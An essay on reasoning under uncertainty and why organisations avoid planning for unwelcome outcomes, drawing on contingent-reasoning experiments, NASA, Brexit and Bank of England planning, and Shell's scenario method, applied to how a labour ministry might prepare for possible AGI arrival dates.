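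A third experiment does pass this test. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Shafir and Tversky had 80 people play a prisoner's dilemma for money, a game in which each player earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. Players cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other had competed, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Anyone who would compete in both known cases should also compete when they don't know, so consistent players would have cooperated at most 19% of the time (3% plus 16%) without knowing.

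Uncertainty isn't the only reason people delay. In the holiday experiment, about 30% paid the $5 even though they already knew their result. In *Weighing waiting*, Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007) suspected that such people lacked confidence in their choice. They asked 160 students whether they would enrol in a course whose excellent professor might be on leave. Almost everyone in an earlier group had been willing to enrol even with the less popular replacement. With six seats left, 48% of students who didn't know who would teach put off deciding, compared with 32% of those who knew it would be the replacement. That difference could easily be due to chance. With one seat left, 21% of the students who knew they would get the replacement put off deciding, while none of those who didn't know who would teach did.

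People can decide under uncertainty when they can easily see what they lose by waiting. A ministry also loses by waiting, but nobody there sees the loss happen.

### Bidding for a company

The holiday problem has no correct answer, because the choice depends on taste. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, used a problem that has a correct answer for anyone who isn't risk-seeking. A company is for sale, and it is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its present owner. It is worth 50% more to the buyer, so 30 or 180. The buyer makes one bid without knowing the value, and the owner accepts any bid that at least matches the company's value to them.

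A bid of 120 is tempting because it always succeeds, but it loses 15 on average. The company is equally likely to be worth 120 or 20 to the seller. If it is worth 120, it is worth 180 to the buyer, who gains 60. If it is worth 20, it is worth 30 to the buyer, who loses 90. A bid of 20 succeeds only if the company is worth 20 to the seller, in which case the buyer gains 10, and otherwise it costs nothing.

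| Bid | If the company is worth 20 | If it is worth 120 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gains 10 | No sale | Gains 5 |
| 70 | Loses 40 | No sale | Loses 20 |
| 120 | Loses 90 | Gains 60 | Loses 15 |

No other bid does better than 20. A lower bid buys nothing, a bid between 20 and 120 overpays for the cheap company without getting the valuable one, and a bid above 120 overpays for both.

The researchers compared this with a version that had no uncertainty. The buyer made a single bid to the owners of two companies, one worth 20 and one worth 120. A bid of 20 bought only the cheap company and gained 10. A bid of 120 bought both, losing 90 on one and gaining 60 on the other, for a guaranteed loss of 30. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, and the researchers doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version so that average earnings matched too.

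Each participant made 20 bids of this kind with varying values, then five more on companies whose two values were close together, such as 50 and 54. The higher bid is best in those five rounds because it makes a profit on either company. To count as consistently right, a participant had to bid low in the last five rounds of the first set and high in all five of the second, so nobody could succeed by always bidding low. Of the 188 participants who bid on one company of uncertain value, 19.7% met this standard, compared with 41.5% of the 183 who bid on two companies of known value.

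A taste for gambling among people who bid 120 explains little of the gap. The researchers later offered participants the same gambles directly, with the possible winnings and losses spelled out. More than two thirds never chose the risky option, and accounting for these choices hardly changed the gap. A gap also remained (65% against 48%) in the five rounds where the higher bid was best regardless of a person's taste for risk.

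Having to consider two cases is hard in itself, and not knowing which one is real makes it considerably harder. Even when there was only one company and participants knew its value, only 62.6% consistently bid exactly that value. Adding a second company of known value lowered that share by about 21 percentage points, and making the value uncertain lowered it by about 22 more. In a second sample, uncertainty accounted for about 40% of the total drop rather than half. The gap between certainty and uncertainty also looks smaller on a looser measure, the share of all bids at the low value. In the first set of rounds, that share was 43% under uncertainty and 54% under certainty, according to the online appendices to *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*.

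### One possibility at a time

Jonathan Evans, whose vitamin-tablet experiment demonstrated belief bias, has proposed a "singularity principle" (unrelated to the technological singularity) that would explain much of this. He thinks people tend to consider only one model of a situation at a time, usually the one that seems most plausible or relevant, and keep it until they find a reason to give it up. A bidder who pictures buying the valuable company bids 120 and doesn't consider the other half of the problem.

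The advice that participants wrote for future bidders fits this account. Someone comparing bids of 20 and 120 needs to consider four outcomes, one for each bid with each value. Only 26.6% of those with the uncertain company mentioned all four in any form, against 52.5% of those with two known companies. Under uncertainty, 52% of the people who mentioned all four bid correctly throughout, compared with 8% of everyone else. Once the researchers took account of who had mentioned all four outcomes, the gap between the two versions shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. (People who are good at the problem probably also write better advice, so this doesn't prove that listing the outcomes made them bid well.)

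About one in eight participants given the uncertain company wrote only about the large gain. Most of them had bid high, but most also turned down the equivalent gamble when they saw its gains and losses side by side. They seem not to have noticed that their bids carried a risk they didn't want.

Telling people about the outcomes they had missed helped surprisingly little. New participants read advice from five earlier ones before bidding, and almost all of them saw at least one piece that covered all four outcomes. Even so, only 24.4% of those bidding on one uncertain company bid correctly throughout, barely more than without advice, compared with 72.5% of those bidding on two known companies. These groups had only about 40 people each, but the result gives reason to doubt that sending a minister a briefing paper on AI scenarios will be enough.

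### Asking about each future separately

"What should we do, given that AGI may come in 2028, 2035 or never?" asks an official to keep three futures in mind at once. Someone who considers one at a time will probably answer for whichever seems most likely, or say that it is too early to tell. A committee could instead ask three questions, and treat the matter as settled in each:

- AGI will arrive in January 2028. What should the ministry do now?
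- AGI will arrive in January 2035. What should the ministry do now?
- AGI will never arrive. What should the ministry do now?

The official writes down an answer to each before anyone discusses how likely it is, and then compares the three.

Some evidence suggests that prompting people to think through each case would help. Tversky and Shafir found that people obeyed the sure-thing principle once they were aware of what they would choose under each outcome. Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found that people make several classic mistakes, including overbidding in auctions, largely because they don't focus on the cases where their choice matters. They choose differently when the problem directs their attention to those cases.

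But people who can answer each question separately don't automatically put the answers together. Some participants in the bidding study first made 25 bids on single companies of known value. When they then bid on the uncertain company, only 27.8% bid correctly throughout, compared with 19.7% of participants who hadn't practised. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Esponda and Vespa in which about three quarters of participants consistently chose correctly when they knew the situation, but only about a fifth did when they later had to choose without knowing it. Comparing the answers therefore needs as much care as answering the three questions.

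None of these studies tested the three questions on officials. The participants were mostly students and online workers, who answered alone and faced two possibilities, usually with known odds. A ministry faces more than two possibilities, has no agreed odds, and needs several people to sign off on the answer. Even the version with two known companies differs from the technique, because participants made one bid for both rather than a separate decision about each.

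In the bidding problem, someone who knew the company's value would bid exactly that, either 20 or 120. Bidding the midpoint, 70, is a mistake because it has the worst average in the table. The correct method is to work out how bids of 20 and 120 would each do in both cases.

A ministry that settled on "some time around 2031" as a compromise date could make the same mistake, preparing too late if AGI comes in 2028 and spending unnecessarily if it never comes. Suppose the ministry answers the three questions at the end of 2026. If AGI is coming in January 2028, a replacement system that takes three years can't be ready, so the ministry should draft rules for simplified emergency payments and train temporary caseworkers. If AGI is coming in 2035, the ministry has time to buy a new system carefully. If AGI is never coming, the ministry should replace the old software when maintenance becomes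 too expensive, and needn't pay for capacity for twice as many claims.

The official then considers each step in the other two futures. Emergency payment rules take little work to draft and would be useful in an ordinary recession, so they may be a robust action, one that performs acceptably in every scenario considered. Thousands of extra caseworkers would have little to do if AGI never came. Waiting until 2031 to order the new system would work well if AGI were certain to arrive in 2035, but the ministry won't know that in 2031. If AGI had arrived in 2028, the ministry would still be running the old software three years later.

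## Why organisations avoid planning for outcomes they reject

An official can work through all three futures, conclude that the emergency payment rules are worth drafting, and then hear from the minister's office that nobody is to draft them. The minister's staff may have reasoned just as well as the official, but other people can read a plan and will draw conclusions from its existence.

Someone at the labour ministry who thinks AGI by 2030 is quite likely could still refuse to draft rules for handling twice as many claims after AGI, for any of three reasons. If the draft leaked, others could present it as a forecast or a promise, just as they can with an official's answer to a committee. The finance ministry might notice that a benefits office with AI caseworkers would need a much smaller budget. Employers who heard that the government was preparing for AGI might stop hiring, which would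 bring on some of the unemployment early.

The timing further discourages planning, because a leak would hurt the current minister this year, while the rules would help only if AGI arrived, perhaps under a different minister.

### Taboo scenarios

Paul Schoemaker, a specialist in scenario planning, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock call outcomes that an organisation's members avoid discussing "taboo scenarios". Wharton@Work's *Taboo Scenarios* (2011) summarises their argument. Their examples include the Challenger space shuttle explosion and the collapse of subprime mortgage lending. They argue that in both cases people had plenty of warning but were unwilling to confront it. People keep quiet to preserve harmony, or because speaking up is dangerous in some organisations. They also filter out signals that don't fit the organisation's values or its picture of how the world works. Schoemaker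 thinks the emotional barriers are often harder to overcome than the cognitive ones.

Their main remedy is to present scenarios as tentative hypotheses, "exploratory, without necessarily any formal endorsement or sanction". A manager can then discuss a disaster without appearing to predict it. They also want leaders to voice unpopular views themselves, reward staff who speak frankly, and give examples of taboo subjects that people should have raised sooner.

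This seems right about organisations whose leaders want to hear bad news and aren't getting it, but it offers much less to staff whose leader imposed the taboo. The label "exploratory" also works only on readers who accept it, and a hostile newspaper has no reason to. For their examples, Schoemaker and Tetlock picked disasters that happened. Organisations presumably also keep quiet about many alarming possibilities that never happen, and without counting those it is hard to say how much harm the silence does.

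People can be hesitant to share scenarios even when nobody has forbidden it. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a large American transportation company whose senior managers wrote scenarios about electric trucks. The discussions were lively, but the group was reluctant to present the results to the company's top executives. One senior engineer explained that they were trained to argue from evidence and data, and that their scenarios "may come across as fiction".

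Better arguments wouldn't have solved the engineers' problem, because they already found the scenarios plausible and nobody has data from the future. The executives might have solved it by asking for some speculative futures, since presenting them would then have been part of the engineers' job. Schoemaker and Phadnis don't report how the executives would have reacted, so the engineers' worry may have been unfounded.

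At an American city's water utility, planners gave their scenarios to operational managers, most of whom didn't know what to do with them. (Managers at the oil company Shell ignored its first scenarios too.) When someone proposed another exercise at the utility ten years later, few people wanted to take part. The managers had received stories about future water supply without any decision that depended on them, and neither fear nor disbelief seems to have been the problem.

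### Johnson Space Center

Leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected the scenarios their planners presented. Steven González and Loizos Heracleous studied the episode, and Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) summarise their study in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*.

In 2005 the new director of a NASA centre asked for a 20-year strategy that anticipated changes in the world around it. Earlier strategies had followed whichever destination in space the president at the time favoured. NASA's Advanced Planning Office assembled a team of "remarkable thinkers", deliberately chosen from outside the leadership, who described three possible futures. In one the centre concentrated on managing programmes, in another it concentrated on running operations extremely well, and in the third it became an "integrator" that linked NASA with commercial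 companies and international partners.

Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and preferred to assume that the centre would keep dominating the field. At a strategic retreat in 2006 they rejected the outward-looking scenarios and wrote their own, which were again about destinations and started from premises that suited them.

The centre's leaders had turned down the role of integrator, but people began to take up the idea during and after the retreat. The centre went on to form alliances, work with industry, start innovation initiatives and appoint a chief technologist. Staff also adopted the vocabulary of scenarios. NASA now describes the centre as positioning itself to be "the preferred go-to-market human spaceflight partner", which is fairly close to the integrator role.

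González and Heracleous attribute the leaders' resistance in 2006 partly to cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the past. More evidence about what companies could build might have helped with these biases, but it might not have changed the leaders' minds. No company had yet put a person into orbit, and it was reasonable to forecast that none would soon. The leaders could have kept that forecast and still asked what the centre should do if the forecast was wrong.

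González and Heracleous also point to habits formed by past success and to the centre's power structure, which evidence about rockets wouldn't have changed. In the integrator future, the leaders would have had to share the work that had made the centre important. The team that wrote it included none of these leaders, which probably helped its members think freely but left them unable to insist on anything. The team wrote the scenarios at the director's request, but that wasn't enough to get them accepted.

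It is harder to tell how much the scenarios contributed to what came later, because this is a single case with nothing to compare it to. González and Heracleous also have some stake in showing that the planners were right. González spent more than three decades at NASA, and Warwick Business School, where Heracleous is a professor, credits their research with directly informing NASA's management strategy. By 2020, when SpaceX began flying NASA astronauts to the International Space Station, the centre would have needed commercial partners whatever anyone had written in 2005. The scenarios may have helped mainly by giving the leaders a name for the change, and some practice in talking about it, before it was obvious.

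### The vote to leave the European Union

British prime minister David Cameron's government campaigned to stay in the European Union in the referendum of 23 June 2016. According to Global Government Forum's *UK cabinet secretaries defend pre-vote Brexit planning* (2016), Cameron banned departments from preparing for a Leave victory and forbade civil servants to talk to the Leave campaign. The Treasury and the Bank of England were exceptions, because they had to prepare for trouble in the financial markets.

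Four weeks after Leave won, the Foreign Affairs Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, published *Equipping the Government for Brexit* (2016), in which it called the decision not to instruct key departments to plan for that result "gross negligence". The journalist Josh May reported in *UK Government 'negligent' for not preparing for Brexit, MPs say* (2016) that the committee also concluded that the decision had made the uncertainty after the vote worse. Civil Service World reported that another parliamentary committee criticised the 2015 national security review for leaving out the possibility of a Leave vote, calling the omission a "failing on the part of the government". Ministers had known that the referendum would fall within the five years the review covered.

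Two weeks after the EU referendum, Philip Hammond, then foreign secretary, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that ministers had discussed contingency planning before the campaign and decided that it wasn't appropriate, except for the markets. His evidence was published as *Foreign Policy Developments July 2016* (2016).

One reason was the risk of a leak. Cameron feared that Leave campaigners would use leaked plans to argue that the government expected to lose. People had already dismissed the government's warnings about leaving as scaremongering, and Hammond worried that leaked departmental papers on the consequences would look like "an unwarranted intervention in the course of the campaign".

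Ministers also argued that there was little to plan. Hammond said that only the markets would react overnight, whereas leaving would take years and its terms would depend on 27 other governments. Oliver Letwin, the minister who took charge of preparations after the vote, said that after Cameron's resignation nobody could impose a ready-made negotiating plan on a new prime minister (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World*, 2016).

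In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons Learned from the EU Referendum* (2016), Sir Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, gave probably the best defence of the decision. Before a general election, officials can prepare for an opposition party's manifesto. The people campaigning to leave had no manifesto and disagreed about what leaving meant. Some of them published a five-point plan late in the campaign. Senior officials studied it, but very little of it happened. If departments had spent months on a detailed plan for leaving, they might well have prepared for the wrong kind of exit.

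Letwin's argument is weaker. As the committee's chairman, Crispin Blunt, pointed out, Cameron had said throughout the campaign that he would stay on whatever the result. So when ministers decided not to plan, they were officially expecting the same prime minister to deal with a Leave vote.

Letwin's own evidence also shows how much officials could do without a negotiating strategy. Less than two weeks after the vote, his unit was gathering staff, compiling facts about trade barriers in each industry, and drafting papers that set out options without recommending any. He called this work "totally necessary and abundantly worthwhile". In April, before the vote, officials could already have noted that Britain was short of trade negotiators, because the EU had handled its trade talks, and that it would need more of them under most versions of leaving.

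Officials had done more than the ban suggests. Parliament had required the government to publish papers on subjects such as alternatives to EU membership, and officials later found the research for these papers useful. In the last 28 days before the vote, when the law restricted what the government could publish about the referendum, Heywood held an away-day at which senior officials discussed what they would face if Leave won. They considered several ideas, including a separate trade department. Heywood didn't think Cameron knew about the away-day, and told MPs that the prime minister "had no reason to be" aware of it. By mid-September the government had set up two new departments and filled about 80% of the senior posts.

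Heywood didn't think he could usefully have done much more. He was defending his own organisation's record, so his judgement deserves some caution. The committee's claim about uncertainty does too. Hammond replied that the uncertainty came from having to negotiate with 27 countries, which no British plan would have prevented. The ban probably delayed preparation by several weeks, but its effect on the years of negotiation that followed is much less clear.

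Ministers accepted that Leave might win, and had the Treasury and the Bank of England prepare for it. They refused to let other departments prepare because they were in the middle of the referendum campaign and thought a leak would damage it. Better arguments about the chance of a Leave vote would therefore hardly have helped. Heywood said that something in the British system makes politicians "very reluctant to put their names to two different scenarios".

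A better argument might have been that the fear of leaks was exaggerated. Officials prepare for a possible change of government before general elections, and Blunt said these preparations never leak. Sir Simon McDonald, the Foreign Office's most senior official, replied that an election is different because it can bring in a completely new government. That constitutional distinction is fair. But even if election preparations did leak, they would embarrass nobody because officials make them every time, whereas a one-off order to plan for Leave would have looked like news.

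The criticism didn't change the government's position. In March 2017 the Foreign Affairs Committee found no evidence of serious planning for leaving the EU without a deal, even though the new government had said it would walk away from a bad one. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2017), the committee warned that repeating the earlier mistake would be "a serious dereliction of duty". (Ministers may have been planning without telling the committee.)

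The second committee, which had questioned Heywood, recommended that civil servants prepare for both outcomes of any future referendum and talk to both campaigns beforehand. The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee Report* (2017) rejected this. It said that the government of the day should decide how officials prepare, and that confidential talks with campaigns were unnecessary because the government would continue in office whatever the result. Letwin had defended the lack of a plan by saying that a new prime minister was about to take over.

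### How the Bank of England planned for the same vote

The Bank of England had already suffered the kind of leak that Cameron feared. In May 2015 someone at the Bank accidentally emailed the Guardian details of Project Bookend, a confidential study of the economic risks of leaving the EU. Channel 4 News' *Email blunder reveals secret Bank Brexit study* (2015) describes the leak and the Labour Party's complaint about "secrecy and concealment". The Bank of England (2015) replied that the work should surprise nobody, because a referendum was stated government policy and assessing the risks was one of its responsibilities. The Bank said it would publish the details at an appropriate time, and it continued the work.

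The Bank of England had also learned about timing from Scotland's independence referendum in September 2014. According to an evaluation of its emergency lending (Bank of England, 2018), planning for the vote began in the second quarter of 2014, but the Bank's governors didn't consider holding extra lending auctions until September. In these auctions, commercial banks borrow central bank money against assets that are hard to sell quickly. By September an announcement might have alarmed the markets, so the governors decided to announce the auctions only if Scotland voted for independence, which it didn't.

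For the EU referendum the Bank started earlier. In March 2016 the governors agreed to hold three extra auctions around the date of the vote, and they announced them soon afterwards. With three months to go, they judged that there was little risk of anyone misreading the announcement. The preparations then became more detailed:

- In April a senior committee oversaw a test of whether the Bank's own balance sheet could withstand heavy borrowing.
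- In early May the governors agreed that supervisors should react calmly if a commercial bank used the emergency facilities, because treating it as an alarm might discourage others from borrowing in time.
- Before the vote, teams wrote step-by-step instructions for their own areas, and supervisors called the banks they were watching most closely at least once a day.

Mark Carney, governor of the Bank of England, told MPs in early 2016 that policymakers were "not making a judgment about the potential outcome of the referendum" (FOX 26 Houston, *Bank of England preparing contingency plans for EU vote*). On the morning after the vote, he could announce that the Bank had more than £250 billion available to lend (Carney, 2016, *Statement from the Governor of the Bank of England*).

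The markets kept working, and Hammond, Letwin and Heywood all praised the planning. But the Bank's evaluators noted that no severe shortage of cash had tested the facilities, and wrote only that the preparations and the reassuring statements afterwards "may have tempered the likelihood" of one. The evaluators worked for the Bank but reported directly to the chair of its board rather than to the staff who had done the planning.

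Planning for a Leave vote was easier for the Bank than for the Foreign Office. The Bank wasn't campaigning, so a leaked plan couldn't show that its side expected to lose. It was responsible for financial stability whoever won, and banks might run short of cash after a Leave vote whatever kind of exit followed. The Bank already had permission to plan, so it didn't need a better argument than the Foreign Office had for taking a Leave vote seriously.

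The Scottish episode suggests that planning for an outcome gets more awkward as it starts to look likely. If the labour ministry wrote its AGI rules during a quiet year, they would attract little attention, but the same rules written after an AI company announced something frightening might look like confirmation that ministers were frightened too.

### Ordering the work

Heywood told MPs that officials cannot plan for outcomes ministers reject "without authority", but that Parliament can give them that authority. Before the Scottish referendum, ministers strictly instructed the civil service not to plan for independence, and it did "zero work" on it. The civil service did more before the EU vote, partly because Parliament had asked for papers on the alternatives to membership.

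An order from outside also partly solves the problem of leaks. People will ask what a minister knows if he or she volunteers a plan for AGI, but when Parliament requires every ministry to write one by the same date, a leaked copy shows only that the ministry obeyed. Some motives for avoiding the subject would remain, since the ministry might still worry about its budget or how the finance ministry would interpret the plan.

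An order can also produce documents that nobody uses. Wade and others studied the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies described in their public reports. According to a summary by Chermack and colleagues, many of the companies treated the work as a "box-ticking" exercise. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or used them in strategy, and only some showed definite changes in investment, business models or risk management. The reports could understate the effect, because companies may make changes that they don't publish. But the companies could also choose their own methods and assumptions, so they could pick favourable futures.

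A labour ministry could meet its obligation the same way, by adding an appendix on AGI to its annual report without letting it affect which benefits software the ministry buys. The committee would discover this by asking which decision the appendix had changed.

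## How Shell's planners built scenarios and presented them to managers

Parliament can order a ministry to write about AGI, but the order can't make anyone act on the result. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell had a similar problem in the early 1970s. Managers did nothing with the first scenarios, even though several managing directors backed the planners' work. Over the following years, the planners found two ways to present an unwelcome future to people who didn't expect it. Pierre Wack, an economist who led the scenario team, listed what would have to happen for the managers' own forecast to come true. Arie de Geus, a later head of planning, told managers to assume the unwelcome event had happened and asked what they would do.

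### From nuclear war to oil

The method came from Herman Kahn, an American defence analyst who began telling short stories at the RAND Corporation in the late 1940s about how hostile countries might use nuclear weapons. According to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, Leo Rosten, an acquaintance from the film industry, suggested calling the stories "scenarios". Kahn had almost no real cases to study. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) recommends invented case histories as a partial substitute, and adds that they force analysts to work through details they could avoid in an abstract discussion.

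Critics told Kahn that scenarios were too far from reality to be useful. Kahn replied that a scenario isn't a prediction, and that nobody can be certain it differs from what will happen. Critics could fairly attack a particular scenario, but even an unrealistic one might help a discussion by showing why something wouldn't happen. Wack later made good use of that idea.

In 1967 Wack, then at Shell's French company, and the Shell planner Ted Newland joined an exercise at Kahn's Hudson Institute. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), they wanted to test the idea that growth could go on forever. Shell's version had two pictures of the world up to 2000. In one, free trade and growth continued. In the other, political conflict restricted the supply of oil and governments took control of energy markets.

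### One forecast for the whole company

Shell was planning from a single forecast. In 1965 it introduced a computerised system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered everything from the oil well to the petrol station. Wack (1985) explains in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* that the system's plans ran six years ahead, with only the first year in detail, and that its designers had unconsciously built it for a world of "more of the same".

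Wack thought forecasts were right often enough for people to trust them, but failed when the world changed, which is when a company most needs them. For example, in the summer of 1981 the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack doubted that better forecasters would solve the problem, and wanted managers to include the uncertainty in their reasoning.

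Six years was also too short for a company whose projects took so long to build and pay off. Shell asked a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors to look ahead 15 years. They confirmed the finding of an earlier study of the year 2000 that buyers would soon be competing for oil, which had long been plentiful. In 1971 Shell began trying out scenarios alongside the old system. It recommended scenarios to the whole group in 1973 and then phased out the old system.

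### Scenarios that managers couldn't use

Wack had first tried the technique in France, where it was unclear whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the government would keep or relax the rules that favoured national oil companies. Combining these possibilities produced four scenarios. Each suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted and managers had no way to choose between them.

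Top managers also couldn't see what to do with the London team's first four scenarios, though these were consistent and covered a wide range. One continued the company's existing outlook. In another, the tax that oil-producing governments collected tripled. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took customers from oil.

Wack pointed out that Shell's managers coped with uncertainty all the time, although planners often conclude at this point that managers can't. The managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on looking for oil, using geological theory, survey results and comparisons with similar rock formations. The scenarios contained nothing comparable on which to base a judgement.

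Wack called these "first-generation" scenarios. Planners need to write them because working through the uncertainties shows how the system fits together, but should then replace them with "decision scenarios" that managers can act on. A labour ministry that plans for AGI arriving in 2028, in 2035 or not at all has written only first-generation scenarios. It can use them to find steps that make sense in all three cases, but not to judge how AI would get from a laboratory into the offices of large employers, or how anyone would notice.

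### What was already fixed

To get beyond first-generation scenarios, Wack's team separated uncertain developments from "predetermined" ones, whose causes had already happened but whose effects hadn't yet appeared. Wack's example is a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that, and Benares two days later.

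The planners started their analysis of oil with demand. For many years the main consuming countries had increased their imports by about 1 million barrels a day each year, and later by about 2 million. The planners expected much larger increases from the mid-1970s. American oil production had peaked, and price regulation had stopped natural gas production from growing. Companies weren't opening coal mines because they expected nuclear power to replace coal, but too few nuclear plants were working. Imported oil therefore had to meet most of the growth in American energy use, which was already enormous and rising by 3% or 4% a year. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and its oil demand by about 20%, fast enough to double in less than four years.

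Most of the extra oil would have to come from the Middle East. Shell had already concluded from its 15-year studies that producers there would limit output, partly to make their oil last. Wack's team then asked what each producing country's government would gain by selling more.

Oil companies planned on Saudi Arabia producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985. At that rate the Saudi government would earn far more than it could usefully spend. It could put the surplus in a bank, where inflation and devaluation would reduce its value, or leave the oil in the ground. Sheikh Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, said that "leaving our crude in the ground is by far more profitable".

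A higher price would make such a government want to sell less. Suppose it can usefully spend $4 billion a year. If it earns $2 a barrel, it has to sell about 5.5 million barrels a day, but at $10 a barrel it has to sell only 1.1 million. Consumers who counted on high prices to increase the oil supply would be disappointed, at least for some years.

Iran's government had a different reason to limit production. The planners expected that for about five years oil companies would find more oil in Iran than they pumped, and that its reserves would then shrink. In every scenario, the number of years the reserves would last fell quickly. Iran would then do better by raising the price than by increasing production. Wack wrote, "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way."

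Other countries, such as Indonesia, badly needed money but had limited oil reserves. Wack concluded that no country had both plenty of oil and plenty of uses for the revenue. If Indonesia had owned Saudi Arabia's oil, the growth Shell was planning for might have been possible.

By 1973 the planners regarded a steep rise in the oil price during the decade as predetermined. They didn't know when it would come, how high the price would go or how governments and companies would respond. These were the critical uncertainties, because a refinery manager's decisions would depend on the answers. The team's 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, when an agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973 with the Arab oil embargo.

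"Predetermined" was probably too strong a word, because Saudi ministers could have decided to pump more oil. The planners inferred what the ministers would do from good evidence about what the ministers would gain and lose.

Wack's account also makes the discovery sound more unusual than it was. Andersson notes that a 1967 study at BP, another oil company, had foreseen restricted supplies. According to strategy+business, people throughout the industry knew that the old arrangements in the Middle East were ending, but nobody was prepared to do anything about it. So Wack's contribution was mostly a way to get managers to take the argument seriously.

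### Three miracles

In September 1972 the planners gave top managers two groups of scenarios. Those in the first group began with a supply disruption and differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with it. Most of Shell still assumed it should find more oil, build more refineries and order more tankers, so managers could easily have dismissed these scenarios as far-fetched.

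The second group started from what the managers already believed, which was that there would somehow be enough energy. The planners then worked out how that could happen. One scenario had enough oil for everyone without any major change, and the planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario because it needed all of the following:

- **Oil companies would have to find enormous reserves everywhere at once.** Shell's own exploration staff gave each oil-producing region a 30% chance of yielding what the forecast needed from it. By 1985 Saudi Arabia would have to supply 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million.
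- **Producing countries would have to sell as much as consumers wanted.** Governments with no use for the extra money would have to run down their only major resource and watch inflation reduce what they had earned.
- **Nothing could go wrong.** In earlier crises someone had always had spare oil to sell. This scenario left no spare capacity, so there could be no war in the region, natural disaster or unexpected peak in demand.

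Without such a list, a planner who says that prices will jump has to prove it, and nobody can prove a claim about the future. A manager who disagrees only has to raise a doubt, such as that nobody knows what the Saudis will do, and the meeting moves on to the next refinery.

Once the manager has seen the list, the same remark counts against him or her. If nobody knows what the Saudis will do, the company shouldn't build refineries on the assumption that they will supply 24 million barrels a day. The manager was already relying on that forecast and now has to defend it. Wack reported that this got top management's attention because the scenarios "destroyed the ground many of them had chosen to stand on".

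The logic is simple. Call the manager's forecast F, and suppose it can come true only if conditions C1, C2 and C3 all hold. Then

P(F) ≤ P(C1 and C2 and C3) ≤ the smallest of P(C1), P(C2) and P(C3).

A manager who accepted the exploration staff's figure couldn't give the forecast more than a 30% chance, even before considering the other two miracles. If the forecast needed big discoveries in three regions, each with an independent 30% chance, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The discoveries probably weren't independent, since better drilling technology would help everywhere, so the chance could be higher, up to 30%.

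The list also avoids some obstacles that psychologists have found. Managers start from their own expectation, so they don't have to suppose something they disbelieve. Jonathan Evans proposed that people tend to keep one picture of a situation until they find a reason to give it up. If he is right, the list helps by giving them reasons. At Shell, some of those reasons came from the company's own exploration staff, whom managers would have found harder to dismiss than an outside futurist.

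### How the argument can go wrong

A planner can make almost any future seem to depend on a series of miracles by describing it in enough detail, so a sceptical manager should also ask for a list of what the disruption would require. Wack did something similar in 1973 when he asked what could delay the disruption. He found only two possibilities. Someone might discover another Middle East's worth of oil in a country that could spend the revenue, or the consuming countries might seize control of the producers. He ruled out both, though he was perhaps too confident about the second.

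The conditions also have to be necessary. Showing that one way for the comfortable forecast to come true is hopeless doesn't rule out the forecast if there are other ways. The planners considered two others. Oil demand would fit the supply if the world economy grew slowly for ten years, but by late 1972 a boom was beginning, and governments were unlikely to accept the unemployment that slow growth would bring. Alternatively, everyone might act sensibly: producers would make concessions, and consumers would immediately cut their use of oil. Wack admitted that he couldn't justify this scenario rationally, but he kept it because the worst doesn't always happen. Shell's operating companies then used it to check plans they had made for a disruption.

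### Speaking to each manager's job

Top managers were convinced enough to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies. The planners then gave the presentation to the next level of management, and the long meetings went well. But a few months later, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on it.

Wack concluded that he should have been trying to change managers' mental models, their pictures of how the business worked. Managers use these models to decide what to do, and they can enjoy a presentation without changing them. The scenarios for 1973 therefore described what the disruption would mean for different managers' own work. Managers who produced oil heard that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and with them Shell's traditional source of profit, while those who refined and sold it heard that they were about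 to join a low-growth industry. A company that built a refinery too early had previously been able to wait a year or two for demand to catch up, but now it might have to wait much longer.

The planners also wrote two "phantom" scenarios for managers who thought the disruption was a long way off. In these scenarios, which the planners themselves considered illusions, the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. A new facility took about 5 years to build and about 15 to pay for. Managers could use the phantom scenarios to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for something that hadn't happened yet. A manager who wanted to order a tanker could work out what the order would cost if the planners were right and what cancelling it would cost if they were wrong, without first deciding when the disruption would come.

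Wack later thought that the six scenarios of 1972 had been far too many, and that they should have had proper names. In his second article, Wack (1985), in *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*, he recalls telling a futurist that another set of six was "impenetrable". *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of both articles, gives his advice on choosing a set:

- Four scenarios is the maximum and three is ideal, with one based on what managers already expect. If every scenario seems alien, managers may feel threatened and reject them all.
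- The other two should describe different worlds. If three scenarios differ only in degree, managers pick the middle one. If there is one good future and one bad one, they split the difference.
- Afterwards, planners should check whether the set left out anything important and whether it led anyone to act differently.

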